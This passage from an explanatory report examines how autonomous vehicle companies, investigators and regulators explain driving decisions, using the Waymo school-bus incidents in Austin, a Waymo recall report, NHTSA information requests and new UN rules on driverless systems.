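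A generated explanation might have helped the agent or misled them. "Waiting because the bus has its stop arms out" would have directed the agent's attention to the arms. But the car sent its question because its software was uncertain. If the software had missed the stop arms, it might have generated an explanation that the signals were off, making a wrong answer more likely. The incident can't establish which would have happened because, as far as the board's account shows, the agent had no such text.

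The case does show that rejecting a correct decision can have worse results than a needless stop. The car was right to wait, and the agent's answer sent it past a bus loading children. The board doesn't report which answer the software considered more likely, so it isn't clear whether the agent overruled a correct prediction or confirmed a wrong one.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when the car can detect the error itself. For example, Waymo cites a video in which one of its cars rejected a suggested path because it detected a cyclist in the way. A car that requests help because it cannot resolve a situation itself has little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing remote staff in the Philippines,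 but the agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan.

The board has not yet determined the probable cause. Safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### An explanation tested by a repair

Waymo had already given a different explanation for some earlier school-bus incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. According to the report, Waymo had changed how its software predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. The fault was therefore partly in an intent model.

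Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour while analysing a rise in how often cars passed school buses. The recall report doesn't mention any text generated by the cars. Waymo writes that the software "reasoned that it should proceed", but this is the company's description of a calculation.

The repair also tested the explanation, much like the intervention experiments on driving VLAs. If Waymo had identified the only cause, removing it should have ended the violations. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after the update.

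The repair may have lowered the rate of incidents even though more occurred after it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, whereas the period after the repair lasted nearly a year. But Waymo's explanation was at best incomplete. For instance, it did not cover wrong answers from remote staff, which contributed to at least one later incident.

### What companies say engineers can do with generated text

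Developers of models that generate text hope the text will help with this kind of work. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo's text for safety cross-checks and for labelling recordings. Wayve, a British self-driving company, developed its LINGO models to comment on driving and answer questions about it.

The Alpamayo and LingoQA results in earlier sections don't measure whether engineers find more faults, or find them sooner, when they read the generated text than when they have only the video and logs.

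Generated explanations seem more promising for searching recordings than for explaining single decisions. An engineer could search the text for "school bus" and review every matching clip. The search would miss any clip in which the model had overlooked the bus, and those might be the clips that matter most. Search would also be less useful when the text is repetitive, as with Alpamayo-1.5's stock sentence about keeping distance.

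Motional instead reuses its remote staff's decisions, writing that plans they have reviewed can become training data. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. An approved plan is a weaker record than a rationale because it shows what a person accepted but not why. If the person approved a bad plan, the model may learn to repeat the mistake.

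### What investigators ask for

When NHTSA began investigating the school-bus incidents, it asked Waymo for a reason in words. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation. It also requires:

- video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- all video of any involvement by remote staff
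- a rendering that shows the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users, synchronised with the video

If this material doesn't make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo has to add views of whatever else influenced the decision. Investigators can therefore check the written explanation against the evidence supplied with it. For example, if Waymo attributed a collision to a pedestrian's sudden movement, investigators could see whether the software had predicted that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb.

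NHTSA doesn't specify who or what should produce the explanation. The company presumably writes it after the incident, with access to far more internal data than an onlooker annotating dashboard video. But the company also has a legal and commercial interest in how the incident looks.

The public may never see the explanation a company gives investigators. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA again asked Waymo to explain the car's decision-making. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the question but not the answer, which was apparently redacted.

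Companies decide much of what else becomes public. Markey had asked about any crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance contributed. On 17 February, five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo declined to provide this information, calling it confidential. The safety board published its account of the Austin incident two weeks later. Motional told Markey that it had no such crashes or near-misses. These documents are valuable because they concern real decisions on public roads, but nobody can calculate an error rate from the cases that companies and investigators choose to publish.

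### What the rules require

A standing order requires companies in the United States to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision five days after it happened. These reports can include a written reason for what the vehicle did. In a report on a collision in Austin, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut as *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo wrote that its car "slowed to a stop to yield to a pedestrian". This is a person's account of what the machine did, worded much like a BDD-X annotation. Readers can't tell from the narrative alone whether the pedestrian caused the stop.

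The order doesn't cover every dangerous decision. NHTSA's request to Waymo distinguishes incidents that companies must report from those they need not. The school bus in Austin carried its own cameras, so investigators had a record that didn't depend on Waymo. A similar mistake on a street without cameras might never be discovered.

International rules focus more on the system as a whole. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They must also test the system virtually, on a track and on real roads,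 and monitor it after deployment, according to a summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case explains in words why the manufacturer considers the vehicle safe, but it does not explain why the vehicle made a particular manoeuvre.

The UN's work on automated driving also covers data recorders. Under a framework definition quoted by Doherty (2021), a recorder stores the system's status, any malfunctions or failures, and the driver's status, so that investigators can establish the cause of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group drafting the requirements later described the main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Neither description includes recording a reason for each decision.

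Such a recorder might have captured little of what went wrong in Austin, where the car continued after an agent gave it false information. Investigators would need the question, the reply and the images on the agent's screen to work out why the agent answered "No". Waymo logs every interaction between its staff and its cars. May Mobility records its staff's screens and logs their proposals, but it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after a session.
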